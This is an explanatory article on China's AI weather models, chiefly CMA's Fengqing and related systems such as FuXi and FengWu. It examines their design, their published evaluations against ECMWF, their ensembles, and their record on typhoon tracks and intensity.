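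Anyone can download and run a version of the model. According to the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) project page, *CMA-AIM-GFS-Fengqing*, it needs 26.5 GB of memory on a graphics processor, which a single high-end card can provide. But the file that CMA and Tsinghua University released as *FengQing Model and Sample Data* (2024) is only 3.3 GB. The 3 billion parameters that Bi and Dai describe would take up 6 to 12 GB at the usual two or four bytes each. The public version is therefore probably smaller than the model they describe, and outsiders who test it may get different results from CMA's.

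The network first compresses the atmosphere into a much shorter description at several scales. It predicts how that description will change, then expands the result into a full grid. A forecaster does something similar by thinking of a typhoon as a position, a size and a strength instead of as wind speeds at thousands of points. But the network learns its own description during training, and people may not be able to interpret it. Bi and Dai call the changes in this description physically interpretable and expect them to offer a new view of how the atmosphere moves, but they give no example of anything meteorologists have learned from it so far.

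### Keeping track of energy

Physics models conserve energy, at least approximately, because their equations require it. An ordinary neural network has no such equations, so it can add or remove a little energy at every step, and the error can build up over a long forecast. Fengqing's developers tried to prevent this by adding an energy term to the training loss, based on Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century way of writing the laws of motion.

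Hamiltonian mechanics starts from a function H, which gives the energy of a system from its positions q and momenta p. Two equations then determine all of the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The first means that position changes faster the more steeply energy rises with momentum. The second means that momentum changes in whichever direction lowers the energy of position, as when a ball picks up speed downhill. Together they keep the total energy constant, because the two contributions to its rate of change cancel:

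dH/dt = (∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q) = 0

A weight on a spring, with position q and momentum p, has energy (q² + p²) / 2 in suitable units, and its equations of motion are dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. On a graph of p against q, the weight moves around a circle forever. If a computer follows it in crude steps, each time adding 0.1 × p to q and subtracting 0.1 × q from p, every step looks nearly right but increases the energy by 1%. After 60 steps, the number in a 15-day forecast, the spring has 82% more energy than it started with.

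Greydanus and colleagues (2019) built conservation into a network in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Their network outputs a single number, which serves as H, and the computer works out the motion from the two equations. The motion conserves whatever energy function the network learns. A later review, *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022), compares a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on a system that should move in a circle. The ordinary network's prediction spirals inwards, while the Hamiltonian network's stays on the circle.

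Fengqing's constraint is looser, because it is only one part of the loss. Bi and Dai don't give the formula, but penalties of this kind usually look something like

loss = forecast error + λ × (unexplained change in energy)²

where λ determines how much the penalty matters. The network can still break the rule if doing so reduces the forecast error by enough. A loose rule suits the atmosphere better than a strict one would, since the real atmosphere isn't a closed system like the ideal spring. It gains energy from the sun and loses it to space.

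Bi and Dai argue that the constraint makes long forecasts considerably more stable and realistic. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with a Fengqing trained without it. The constraint may also fail to prevent the smoothing that affects other AI weather models, because wind accounts for far less than 1% of the atmosphere's energy. Most of the energy is heat and the potential energy of air held up against gravity, so a forecast could lose much of the wind in its storms and hardly change the total energy.

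### Rain, sunshine and dangerous weather

Fengqing's original 69 variables did not include rain, a serious gap for the national weather service of a flood-prone country. Version 1.5 added rainfall over each six-hour step. CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported that an upgrade in December 2025 added 11 variables, including rain and solar radiation.

The network predicts linked variables together, such as cloud and the sunlight it lets through to the ground. Two separate models could forecast thick cloud and bright sunshine for the same afternoon. Each forecast might look reasonable alone, so the operator of a solar farm would have to guess which to believe. A network that derives both from one internal description is more likely to keep them consistent, because they never conflict in its training data.

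Version 1.5 also gives dangerous weather more weight in training. Suppose that in a certain weather pattern there is a one-in-five chance of 80 mm of rain, and that otherwise it stays dry. With ordinary squared error, the best single forecast is the average, 16 mm, which would alarm nobody. If errors on the wet days count eight times as much, the best forecast becomes

(8 × 0.2 × 80) / (8 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 53 mm

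That exceeds the 50 mm threshold for heavy rain. The model now predicts all of these storms, but four out of five of its warnings are false alarms. Its threat score rises from 0 to 0.2, although it is no better at predicting which days will be wet. A developer can thus improve a rain score partly by making the forecasts wetter, so a fair comparison of two models requires checking how often each one predicts heavy rain.

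### The evaluation on 2024 weather

*Performance Evaluation on Operational Application* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published test of Fengqing. It compares Fengqing with ECMWF's physics model on the weather of 2024 in China and the surrounding area. The team came from the National Meteorological Center, Tsinghua and an AI institute in Xiong'an, near Beijing, so developers were evaluating their own model. Fengqing launched only in June 2024, and its first version did not forecast rain, so at least some of the forecasts must come from trials or later reruns, which did not have to meet the deadlines of daily service.

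Fengqing's forecasts of 500-hectopascal geopotential stayed skilful for more than ten days. Bi and Dai put the figure at 10.5 days, about the same as the original results for FuXi and FengWu. The tests differed, but the similar results suggest that CMA caught up with the developers of those models using Chinese training data.

The temperature results are more striking. Li, Luo and colleagues found that Fengqing's errors were significantly lower than those of ECMWF's model, by as much as 37.66%, both near the ground and about 1.5 km up. If ECMWF's typical error were 2 °C, a reduction of that size would lower it to 1.25 °C. But 37.66% is the largest improvement in the comparison, and the typical one could be much smaller. Physics models also have persistent local errors in temperature near the ground, for example where the model's hills are lower than the real ones, and weather services routinely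 correct these afterwards with simple statistics. Comparing Fengqing with corrected ECMWF forecasts would better show what it adds for a forecaster.

For heavy rain, the team reported a threat score 43.53% higher than ECMWF's at lead times of 73 to 168 hours, or roughly days four to seven. With that much notice, reservoir managers can still make room for a flood without a sudden release, so an improvement would be valuable. But threat scores for heavy rain that far ahead are usually low, so the absolute gain may be small.

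Suppose that heavy rain falls at 100 stations and that each model predicts it at 120. If ECMWF's model is right about 20 of them, it has 80 misses and 100 false alarms, which gives it a score of 0.10. A score 43.53% higher is about 0.14, which takes roughly 28 hits. Fengqing would correctly predict heavy rain at eight more stations than ECMWF's model, but it would still have 72 misses and 92 false alarms. An official deciding on an evacuation five days ahead would be in nearly the same position with either model.

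The China Meteorological Administration was more modest when it announced version 1.5, describing Fengqing's threat scores for rain as "comparable" to those of physics models over ten days. Both statements can be true, because the announcement covers rain in general over the whole period, while the 43.53% figure applies to heavy rain over a few days in one part of the world. A reader who knew only that figure would expect too much of Fengqing's ordinary rain forecasts.

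The team's account of typhoon tracks also varies. The journal abstract calls Fengqing's track forecasts superior to those of ECMWF's model, but a conference abstract, *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"* (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026), calls them only "marginally superior". Both abstracts describe the same evaluation, with the same lead author, percentages and year of weather. The cautious wording is safer to rely on until somebody tests the model on more seasons.

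Both abstracts report that Fengqing makes typhoons too weak and that its forecasts have too little activity at longer lead times. Activity is the meteorologists' term for how much the weather in a forecast varies, and one measure of it is the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from normal. If the temperature at some place typically strays 4 °C from normal and the forecasts stray only 3 °C, their activity is a quarter too low. Anomaly correlation is largely unaffected by this fault, so Fengqing can pass the ten-day test and still poorly predict how severe the weather will be on day ten.

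Bi and Dai find this problem in AI weather models generally and attribute it partly to the rarity of extremes in the training data. They add that the models do not represent cause and effect in any depth, and that their forecasts drift towards the average as lead time grows. The energy constraint and the heavier weights do not appear to have removed the problem from Fengqing.

### The 2026 ensemble

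CMA is trying to address some of this by running many forecasts instead of one. Zhao Guangli (2026) reported in *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！* that in October 2026 a new system, the Fengqing ensemble V1.0, passed the review CMA requires before daily use. Its developers tested it on weather from January 2025 to August 2026. The average of its individual forecasts was skilful at 500 hectopascals for 11 days. That is half a day longer than Bi and Dai's figure for the single forecast, but averaging alone raises this score because it smooths out details on which the individual forecasts disagree.

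The ensemble's own scores are more informative. One of them, the continuous ranked probability score, takes the average distance between the members and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between the members themselves. Say that one member predicts 10 mm of rain, another predicts 20 mm, and 12 mm falls. The members miss by 2 and 8 mm, an average of 5. The average distance between members, counting each one's zero distance from itself, is also 5, so the score is

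5 − 5 / 2 = 2.5 mm

Lower scores are better. A single forecast of 15 mm would score 3, so the pair scores better because it showed that the outcome was uncertain. The developers also compared the ensemble's spread with its error. In a good ensemble the two are about equal. If the spread is much smaller than the error, the ensemble is overconfident, and a forecaster who concluded that Fujian was safe because no member brought the typhoon there would sometimes be badly wrong.

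According to Zhao Guangli, the ensemble did well on these measures and beat both ECMWF's physics ensemble and its AI ensemble on some of them. Broader claims appeared within a day. On 17 October, IT Home's *我国首个全自主可控气象AI集合预报系统“风清”正式投入业务运行* (2026), which drew on a Hong Kong newspaper, said Fengqing beat ECMWF's AI ensemble on many core measures, including accuracy and spread. Eastmoney's *“风清”人工智能全球短中期集合天气预报系统V1.0投入运行* (2026) carried an announcement by the National Supercomputing Internet, a partner in the project, that Fengqing was better overall. Zhao's account is the closest to the review, and nothing in the later reports supports their broader claims.

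The review was hardly independent. The experts came from eight institutions, four of which had developed the system: the National Meteorological Center, the National Meteorological Information Center, the institute in Xiong'an and the computer maker Sugon. Three of the others belong to CMA. Only the Institute of Atmospheric Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was neither a developer nor part of CMA. The panel may be a sensible one for deciding whether the software is ready for use, because it includes the people who will run it, but it is a weak check on a claim to have overtaken ECMWF.

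IT Home and Eastmoney reported that the ensemble had entered service. If they are right, it was not yet available during Maysak, Bavi and Dolphin, when forecasters had only the single Fengqing forecast.

### How forecasters use it

Zhao Yimeng (2025) reported in *Growing AI role in weather forecasts* that CMA had rolled Fengqing out across the country by December 2025, with pilot versions in some regions, including Hebei. Forecasters compare it with other models on a platform with five physics models and two AI models. They use the AI forecasts alongside the physics models because the two types tend to fail in different ways. A forecaster can be fairly confident if all seven models place a rain band over the same river, but if the AI models place it 200 km south of the physics models, the forecaster has to consider which type usually does better in that situation.

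Going with the majority of models would be a poor way to decide, because similar models can share a flaw. If five physics models give one forecast and two AI models give another, the five may all rely on a similar approximation for thunderclouds, and the two may both smooth their forecasts. A forecaster who knows that Fengqing underestimates typhoon winds can take the storm's position from Fengqing and its strength from elsewhere.

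CMA's examples of success are few and vague. Cao Yong, who heads forecasting technology research at the National Meteorological Center and co-wrote the evaluation, told Zhao Yimeng that, four days ahead, Fengqing had "successfully captured the overall trend" of the long, scattered rainstorms in North China in the summer of 2025. Knowing the trend helps to put a province on alert, but it doesn't identify which valley will flood. Cao said Fengqing had also predicted the timing, duration and intensity of the region's first snowfall that winter. Cao gave no error figures for either case and didn't say how often Fengqing was wrong.

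Other meteorologists at the same event acknowledged the models' limits. Lu Bo, vice-president of the Xiong'an institute, said that flood-season rain in southern China often lasts long and stays fairly steady, while the north gets sudden, violent and very local downpours that are much harder to predict. Distant typhoons set off some of them. As an example of a failure, Lu cited a forecast by Fengshun, the model for longer ranges. It correctly placed North China's July rain belt by the end of June, but did worse than physics models on the August one.

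### Where the initial state comes from

Fengqing was trained on Chinese data, but its forecasts may still depend on foreign systems because each one also needs an initial state. The public version doesn't include initial states, so users have to provide two recent states in the right format, from whatever source they have.

The same AI model can run from initial states from several sources. Korea's weather service has run Pangu and two American AI models since 2024 from initial states made with three physics models: its own, the Unified Model and ECMWF's, according to Shin, Choi and Park (2026), in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes how the Guangdong Meteorological Observatory in China has run Pangu from ERA5 and from ECMWF's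 operational analysis. A Chinese model run on a Chinese computer can thus still depend on daily data from Europe. FengWu's developers also gave the operational version extra training on ECMWF's analyses from 2017 to 2021, according to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, which should make it work best with initial states of that kind.

Fengqing was trained on CMA's reanalysis, so initial states from CMA's own system would be the natural match. IT Home described the new ensemble as China's first operational AI ensemble with fully home-grown data, model and computing power, but didn't distinguish the training data from the data that start each forecast. Bi and Dai name the training data but not the source of the daily initial states. The claim of full independence is therefore well supported for training but less so for daily forecasts.

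CMA eventually plans to have AI produce the initial state too. On 19 December 2025 it released Fengyuan, which chief scientist Wang Yaqiang said could generate global forecasts directly from observations (Zhao Yimeng, 2025, *China unveils a new AI meteorological model*). *中国の気象AIが新たなスピードを実現* (People's Daily Online, 2026) still described it that way in September 2026. But at the launch Wang also called an observation-driven model the "long-term goal", which suggests that version 1.0 only partly achieved this.

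Fengyuan's design explains how both descriptions can be partly right. One module produces an initial state from satellite and ground-station measurements, which gives observations a more direct role than in Fengqing. But the module also needs a background field, which is an earlier estimate of the atmosphere on a full grid. One part of the network processes the background and another processes the scattered measurements, and an attention step, like those in Pangu's transformer, combines them. This is a learned version of the weighted average that corrects a 28 °C forecast with a 29 °C thermometer reading.

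If the background comes from a physics model, Fengyuan still depends on one for every forecast. If it is Fengyuan's own forecast from six hours earlier, the system can in principle run without any physics model. However, errors can then carry over from one forecast to the next, and there may be too few measurements over the open ocean to correct them.

Other Chinese teams, including the makers of FuXi Weather, have attempted the closed loop. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025) reported in *XiChen* that a system meant to run independently of physics models made skilful forecasts for more than 8.25 days. Fengqing's figure is about two days longer. The tests differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much forecast range a weather service might lose today by doing without physics models altogether.

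CMA's notice on the World Meteorological Organization website, *Meteorological AI science model "Fengyuan" of CMA released* (2025), presents Fengyuan as an open-source platform for research, and Wang expected it to support daily forecasting only after further tests. CMA is also still investing in physics-based models. In September 2026 its modelling center and Sugon announced that a new physics model had computed a ten-day global forecast on a 5 km grid in about an hour, using 3,840 Chinese accelerator chips (Zhao Guangli, 2026, *国家超算互联网发布气象领域重大应用成果*). Fengqing produces a 15-day forecast in three minutes, but its grid has only about one twenty-fifth as many points at each level.

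## Forecasting where a typhoon goes and how strong it gets

Fengqing, like most other AI weather models, predicts typhoons' paths well but underestimates their strength. These are largely separate problems because winds spanning thousands of kilometres carry a typhoon along, while its strength depends mainly on a core that may be less than 100 km wide.

### Steering winds and the inner core

A typhoon drifts with the air around it. Zhang Tao, a chief forecaster at CMA's National Meteorological Center, said in Xinhua's *台风预报* (2026) that the subtropical high has the most influence on its path. Air circles the high clockwise, so the wind on the high's southern side blows from the east. While the high is strong, a typhoon to its south keeps moving west, usually into the South China Sea. If the high weakens, retreats or splits, the typhoon can reach the high's western side, where the wind blows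 from the south, and turn towards eastern or even north-eastern China. Two typhoons close together can also change each other's course.

The high weakens slightly at night, which makes it easier for a typhoon to move north. Li Yongze, a forecaster in Guangdong, gave this as a reason Bavi and Noul both landed at night. The effect on landfalls in general must be small, since China had 345 by day and 356 by night from 1949 to 2025.

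A typhoon's velocity is roughly the average wind through a deep layer of the surrounding air, which meteorologists call the steering flow. If a model's steering flow is wrong by a steady 1 metre per second, the forecast centre is 86 km off after a day and 432 km off after five. China's official forecasts are off by about 60 km after a day, which corresponds to a steering error of only 0.7 metres per second. Errors this small are achievable because the steering winds cover a huge area and change fairly slowly. A grid with points 25 km apart represents the subtropical high easily, and a little smoothing distorts it only slightly.

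The strongest winds are in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye. If the eye is 40 km across, a 25 km grid has one or two points across it. The smallest feature that a model can properly represent is larger still, at about seven grid spacings, or 175 km for FuXi, according to Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*. The training loss then blurs the peak winds further. A network can therefore forecast a typhoon's track correctly without producing a realistic eyewall.

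### The forecasts for Dolphin and Bavi

Sun Zhi of Techwind told Hall and Yang that FengWu had predicted Typhoon Dolphin's landfall five days ahead, to within 30 minutes and 30 km. We can judge this claim by estimating how often a good model would be that accurate. Pu and colleagues found that FuXi's five-day track error averaged 272 km across 12 typhoons, compared with 382 km for ECMWF's physics model. If FengWu is as accurate as FuXi and its errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, the standard deviation of its error in any one direction is about 217 km.

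If Dolphin met the coast head-on at 20 km an hour, half an hour corresponds to 10 km of travel. A forecast has an 11% chance of being within 30 km along the coast and a 3.7% chance of being within 10 km along the path. The chance of both is

0.11 × 0.037 = 0.004

or about 1 in 250. If Sun's figures are right, FengWu was lucky as well as skilful, and nobody should expect the same precision from its next five-day forecast.

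Such luck is less surprising when there are many forecasts to choose from. An AI weather model can run four times a day for every storm, and Techwind could instead have quoted an equally good forecast made four or six days ahead, or one for another typhoon. Sun didn't say what FengWu's other forecasts for Dolphin showed.

Other forecasters also expected Dolphin to hit this part of China. On 30 July, ten days before landfall, Vietnam's weather service expected it to head for the coast of Fujian and Zhejiang, according to DTiNews' *Typhoon Dolphin continues to strengthen*. At about the same time, the newsletter post *Super Typhoon Dolphin* still treated Korea as a possibility. On 7 August, Weathernews' *Typhoon DOLPHIN* (2026) forecast landfall on the coast between Zhejiang and northern Fujian, and Weathernews reported that the Japanese forecast put landfall around 10 August. Dolphin landed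 on that stretch on the evening of the 9th. FengWu's forecast was far more exact and came three days earlier, but officials could not have relied on that precision without knowing in advance that this forecast would be one of the accurate ones.

Niu Zeyi claimed in China Daily that the Shanghai Typhoon Institute's hybrid model accurately forecast Typhoon Bavi 108 hours ahead. This is harder to check because the claim didn't include an error in kilometres. If Niu was counting back from landfall, the forecast dates from the late morning of 7 July. At that range, a forecast that was off by 200 km might reasonably count as accurate. Niu also didn't say whether the claim was about Bavi's track, place of landfall or intensity, although the model forecasts both track and intensity.

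One storm is a poor basis for ranking forecasters, even when the record is complete. *薔琵颱風6國預報準度大PK！* (Lin, 2026) reported a weather page's comparison of six weather services on an October typhoon, based on about 45 forecasts. The American service's average error over lead times of one to five days was 91.4 km, compared with 94.9 km for Taiwan's and 95.3 km for China's. Taiwan's service was the most accurate at 24 hours and the American one at 120 hours. Japan's came last overall, with a five-day error of 221 km. The top five were within 10 km of one another, so another typhoon could easily have reversed their order.

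### What whole seasons show

CMA's average 24-hour track error for a season, which includes the bad forecasts that go unmentioned at news conferences, fell from 65 km in 2020 to 58 km in 2025, according to The Star's *Strides in weather forecasting* (2026). In late July 2026, Xinhua gave the usual error as about 60 km, compared with 40 km for Noul. The 60 km figure is rounded and comes from the middle of the season, so it doesn't show whether 2026 was better or worse than 2025. It also can't be used to check the claims about Dolphin and Bavi, because those concern forecasts four or five days ahead.

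Taiwan's 24-hour track error fell at the same time, from 65 km in 2024 to 57 km in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). That is a 12% drop in one year, compared with an average of 2.7% a year since 2000. Taiwan's weather service linked the improvement to AI models, which is plausible, but forecasters use many models to produce these official forecasts, and some seasons are easier to forecast than others.

The US National Hurricane Center adjusts for easy seasons with a simple baseline model. The baseline extrapolates a storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms, and contains no information about the current atmosphere. The skill of a forecast is

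100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A forecast error of 58 km gives a skill of 52% if the baseline error is 120 km, but only 42% in an easier year when the baseline error is 100 km. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecast Verification Report* that the baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the center's 24-hour errors from 1990 to 2009. CMA's fall from 65 to 58 km is not adjusted for difficulty, so easier typhoons may account for some of it.

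The same report gives a good example of testing an AI model over a season. It compares forecasts only for times when all the competing models had one, so no model benefits from lacking forecasts for the difficult cases. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. That was the first season in which the center used AI models in real time.

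The most useful test for the Pacific comes from the Typhoon Committee, a body of Asian and Pacific weather services under the United Nations. Its *Activity Report 2025* compares 19 sets of AI forecasts for the 2024 season. FengWu and FuXi were among the models with the smallest track errors. As a group, the AI models were more accurate than the official forecasts and two leading physics models, and their advantage grew with lead time.

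The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the AI models. For the group average, the evaluators picked the best AI model from each contributing service after seeing the results, but forecasters can't know in advance which model will perform best. The evaluators made no such selection among the official forecasts or physics models.

The evaluators also found that the same network could give substantially different track errors at different weather services, even from the same initial state. An AI weather model produces grids of wind and pressure, and a separate program locates the typhoon in them. CMA looked for the lowest pressure, while Hong Kong and Korea used a more elaborate tracking program. The tracking method and other details of the set-up affect the apparent accuracy of FengWu or Pangu. The initial state matters too, and CMA uses ECMWF's to run its AI models for typhoons, including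 Fengqing.

One storm can distort a season's average track error. Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) evaluated forecasts for the 27 named storms of 2025 from five weather services, eight physics models, six AI models and five ensembles. Track errors at 24 hours were lower than in 2024, and some were close to record lows, but at longer lead times many forecasts took Typhoon Halong much too far west. If, for example, 26 storms had an average five-day error of 250 km and one had an error of 1,000 km, the season's average would be 278 km with each storm counted equally. A model that happened to get that storm right would then look about 10% better than the rest.

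Combining AI and physics models reduces the risk of depending on one that fails. Researchers at the Japan Meteorological Agency tested combinations of four physics models and three AI models on all typhoons from 2021 to 2024, according to the Typhoon Committee. Mixtures of the two types were more accurate than the AI models alone. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 200 km, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

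200 × √((1 + r) / 2)

If two forecasts of a typhoon's position each have a root-mean-square error of 200 km, the error of their average is 190 km when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 161 km when the correlation is 0.3. AI models that share training data and an initial state probably make similar mistakes, so adding a physics model can improve the average even if that model is slightly less accurate on its own.

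Hong Kong began using AI models for official track forecasts in 2025. Choy and colleagues found that these models had smaller track errors than the physics models they examined, settled on the right track earlier, and changed less from one run to the next. Steadier forecasts help people decide whether to close a port, since each reversal costs money and weakens trust. The team proposes combining AI and physics models in a "grand ensemble" to make warnings more robust. They caution that their evidence covers one season, one region and a selection of models.

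It is less clear how well AI models predict sharp turns. Before Danas formed in July 2025, most AI models had correctly predicted its right-angle turn towards Taiwan by 1 July, while the physics models still kept it over the open Pacific. The physics models shifted towards the correct track over the next two days. Japanese researchers also found that Pangu stayed accurate for typhoons with unusual tracks in 2021 to 2023, although it did not resolve the cases in which many physics models failed badly. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that physics models predicted such typhoons better. The answer probably depends on which turns a study includes and how far ahead it looks.

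### How FuXi-CNOPs builds an ensemble

An ensemble would have helped an official judge the five-day forecast for Dolphin, because the spread of its forecasts indicates how large the error is likely to be. To build one, forecasters have to choose small changes to the initial state, but most random changes hardly affect the typhoon. FuXi-CNOPs, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Fudan University, searches for the changes that affect it most.

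The second half of the name stands for "conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations". If *x* is the initial state, δ a small change to it, and M the forecast model, the system looks for the δ that maximizes

‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first expression measures how much the forecast changes. The second keeps the initial change within a fixed size, because any forecast will change if the alteration is big enough. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

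1. FuXi makes a 12-hour forecast from ERA5, and the result serves as the initial state. The forecast that starts from it is the control.
2. The computer adds a small change to the wind and temperature, runs FuXi for another 12 hours, and measures how much the winds around the typhoon differ from the control.
3. It then works backwards through the network to find how to alter the initial change so that the difference grows. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's parameters, so the software already exists.
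4. After many repetitions, the result is the change with the largest effect. The computer then looks for the most effective change with a completely different pattern, and continues until it has 15.
5. It adds each of the 15 changes to the initial state for one forecast and subtracts it for another. With the control, that makes 31 forecasts.

For a physics model, the third step requires a special companion program that takes years to write. Neural networks don't need one, an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

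The changes the system finds make meteorological sense. For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, they were concentrated in the storm's spiral rainbands, which often touch the edge of the subtropical high. A slight error there can change whether the forecast typhoon continues west or turns north.

The average of the 31 tracks is the best single estimate, and the spread is how far the tracks lie from that average. The system selected the initial changes for their large effects, so the forecasts aren't a random sample of what might happen. The share of forecasts that bring the storm to Fujian is a sensible probability only if the size of the changes, ε, is right. The team chose ε by experiment, and the resulting spread nearly matched the average error.

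Li, Duan and colleagues tested the system in 91 forecasts of 62 storms from 2018 to 2023. Of these storms, 35 were in the western Pacific and the rest were in the Atlantic, although Chinese reports call all 62 typhoons. FuXi-CNOPs was about as accurate as ECMWF's physics ensemble for the first 12 hours and became more accurate between 18 and 24 hours. From 36 hours to five days, its advantage was statistically significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient threshold. The largest reduction in average track error at any lead time, compared with ECMWF's ensemble, was 32.33%.

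Du (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts* that the system reduced "maximum track errors" by up to 32.33%, which suggests that the worst forecasts improved by a third. In the paper, however, 32.33% is the largest reduction in *average* error at any lead time. The difference matters for evacuations because the worst forecasts can leave people in the wrong place.

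The advantage over ECMWF is probably smaller in daily use, when ERA5 isn't available. Starting from a 12-hour forecast removes only some of the benefit of using ERA5. The storms in ECMWF's forecasts also moved too slowly on average and too far to the left of the real track. Forecasters can correct for regular biases like these, which would probably narrow the gap.

FuXi-CNOPs was also slightly worse than ECMWF's ensemble at separating places that the storm would strike from places it would miss. The difference is small, but a city government would want to know whether the storm will hit. Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026) emphasized that the system needs fewer forecasts, 31 against 51, but running another 20 with an AI model takes very little computing. Duan told Du that the team hopes to improve intensity forecasts later.

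### Ensembles that are too confident

FuXi-ENS, another ensemble from Fudan, learns during training how to vary its forecasts according to the weather. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared its 48 forecasts with ECMWF's 51 for all 90 tropical cyclones worldwide in 2018. Including every storm that year avoids the suspicion that the team chose favourable ones. FuXi-ENS had smaller track errors, although it too started from ERA5.

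Typhoon Kong-rey shows where some of the improvement came from. FuXi-ENS forecasts from 28 September 2018 correctly predicted a deep trough over Japan and Korea a week later. The trough and the subtropical high together turned the typhoon north-east. ECMWF's ensemble average lacked the trough, so it had no mechanism to turn the storm properly.

In most of the five-day forecasts, FuXi-ENS was overconfident, with an error larger than its spread. ECMWF's ensemble was underconfident, with a spread larger than its error. Too much spread leads officials to evacuate people unnecessarily, which is expensive but less deadly than leaving them in the storm's path. Liu and colleagues describe FuXi-ENS's narrower spread mainly as a strength, which it would be if its errors were equally small. The Hong Kong Observatory has tried using FuXi-ENS to forecast the probabilities of typhoon tracks in real time.

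A more basic doubt is whether errors grow realistically in AI weather models. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance in a thundercloud can spread until it alters the weather hundreds of kilometres away, which is called the butterfly effect. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023), a summary of work by Selz and Craig, reports that such disturbances grew much more slowly in an AI model than they do in reality. An ensemble started from tiny random changes would therefore have too little spread, and its forecasts would agree more closely than the real uncertainty justifies. Sidik added that this isn't what limits forecasts today, because errors in measuring the atmosphere still matter far more than the butterfly effect.

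Pu and colleagues partly answer this. For 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023, they used the same kind of search as FuXi-CNOPs to find the changes that would most alter a five-day forecast, then put the changes found with FuXi into a physics model. In both models, these changes had larger effects than random changes of the same size, which suggests that FuXi's error growth is not merely an artefact of the network. For Chanthu, they moved the five-day position by more than 1,400 km, and the track bent towards southern China instead of curving north.

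This shows that FuXi responds to the right large-scale errors, but it doesn't contradict Selz and Craig. Pu and colleagues made their changes about as large as today's errors in the initial state, and removed patterns smaller than about 200 km during the search. They also left out moisture, because AI models still handle it poorly. Butterfly-effect errors start much smaller, usually in clouds and rain. A forecaster can reasonably use a carefully designed FuXi ensemble for typhoon tracks, but shouldn't use FuXi to estimate how far ahead weather is predictable in principle.

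### Why intensity is harder

AI models have a much worse record on intensity. In the Typhoon Committee's test of the 2024 season, all the AI models whose winds the evaluators could check underestimated typhoon strength on average. The official forecasts and physics models often had less than half the bias. The AI models were especially poor at predicting rapid intensification, though they had some success in predicting when storms would weaken. Yang and colleagues found that physics models still forecast intensity better in 2025, but that the AI models' underestimates had shrunk.

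The choice of reference data can hide a model's tendency to underestimate typhoon intensity. For Kong-rey, FuXi-ENS closely followed the rise in wind speed in ERA5, but ERA5 also has a coarse grid and shows strong typhoons as weaker than they were. Liu and colleagues found that FuXi-ENS systematically underestimated intensity when compared with the official record of observed storms.

CMA's National Meteorological Center corrects the winds in AI forecasts with a second network, trained to estimate a typhoon's usual strength from the forecast circulation around it. According to the Typhoon Committee's report, this removes the average bias and reduces the typical error by 40%. The method works to the extent that the error is regular. If a FengWu forecast of 35 metres per second usually means 45 in reality, the network can learn to correct it. It can't recover details of the eyewall missing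 from the original forecast, so two storms with similar surroundings but different cores will get similar corrections.

Hong Kong uses a regional physics model to add the detail that a global AI model misses. The AI model predicts the large-scale winds, and the physics model uses them to compute the typhoon's core on a finer grid. In a case study, this combination reproduced the rapid intensification of Yagi in 2024 with a small error. Japanese researchers instead gave an AI model a finer grid around Japan, and it could then produce very strong typhoons. Both results suggest that the coarse grid of global AI models is a large part of the problem. One storm and one demonstration are too little evidence to show how reliable either method is.

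A finer grid doesn't help if the training data contain too few strong storms. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an AI model backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. They trained one version on the full weather data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5, which have winds of about 50 metres per second or more. They used both to forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

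The version trained only on weaker storms could not forecast the strongest ones accurately, yet both versions forecast global weather about equally well. A developer looking at the usual scores could therefore miss that a model would fail on the most dangerous storms.

The team also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill in forecasting category 5 storms there, so the network had learned something from strong storms elsewhere. Chinese models have trained on the many violent typhoons in the western Pacific since 1979, so the experiment raises more concern about a future typhoon stronger than any on record. The team didn't test FengWu, FuXi or Pangu, but these models learn in a similar way, and the researchers expect the result to apply to other AI models.

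### Reading a typhoon from space

Forecasters are also unsure how strong a typhoon is when they start an intensity forecast. Few instruments lie in its path at sea, so they mostly estimate its wind speed from satellite images. CMA uses a neural network that compares the typhoon's cloud pattern with those of earlier storms. In tests on 2020 data, the network's average error was 3.9 metres per second and its root-mean-square error was 5.4.

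On 29 October 2026, the National Satellite Meteorological Center presented a newer system that writes typhoon assessments, according to China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026). The system combines more than 20 kinds of data from the Fengyun satellites, analyses cloud images every 15 minutes, and produces a text report within 27 seconds. The report covers the typhoon's position, strength and temperature structure, the likely effects of its wind and rain, and how it may develop. Forecasters used the system for Typhoon Surigae in September.

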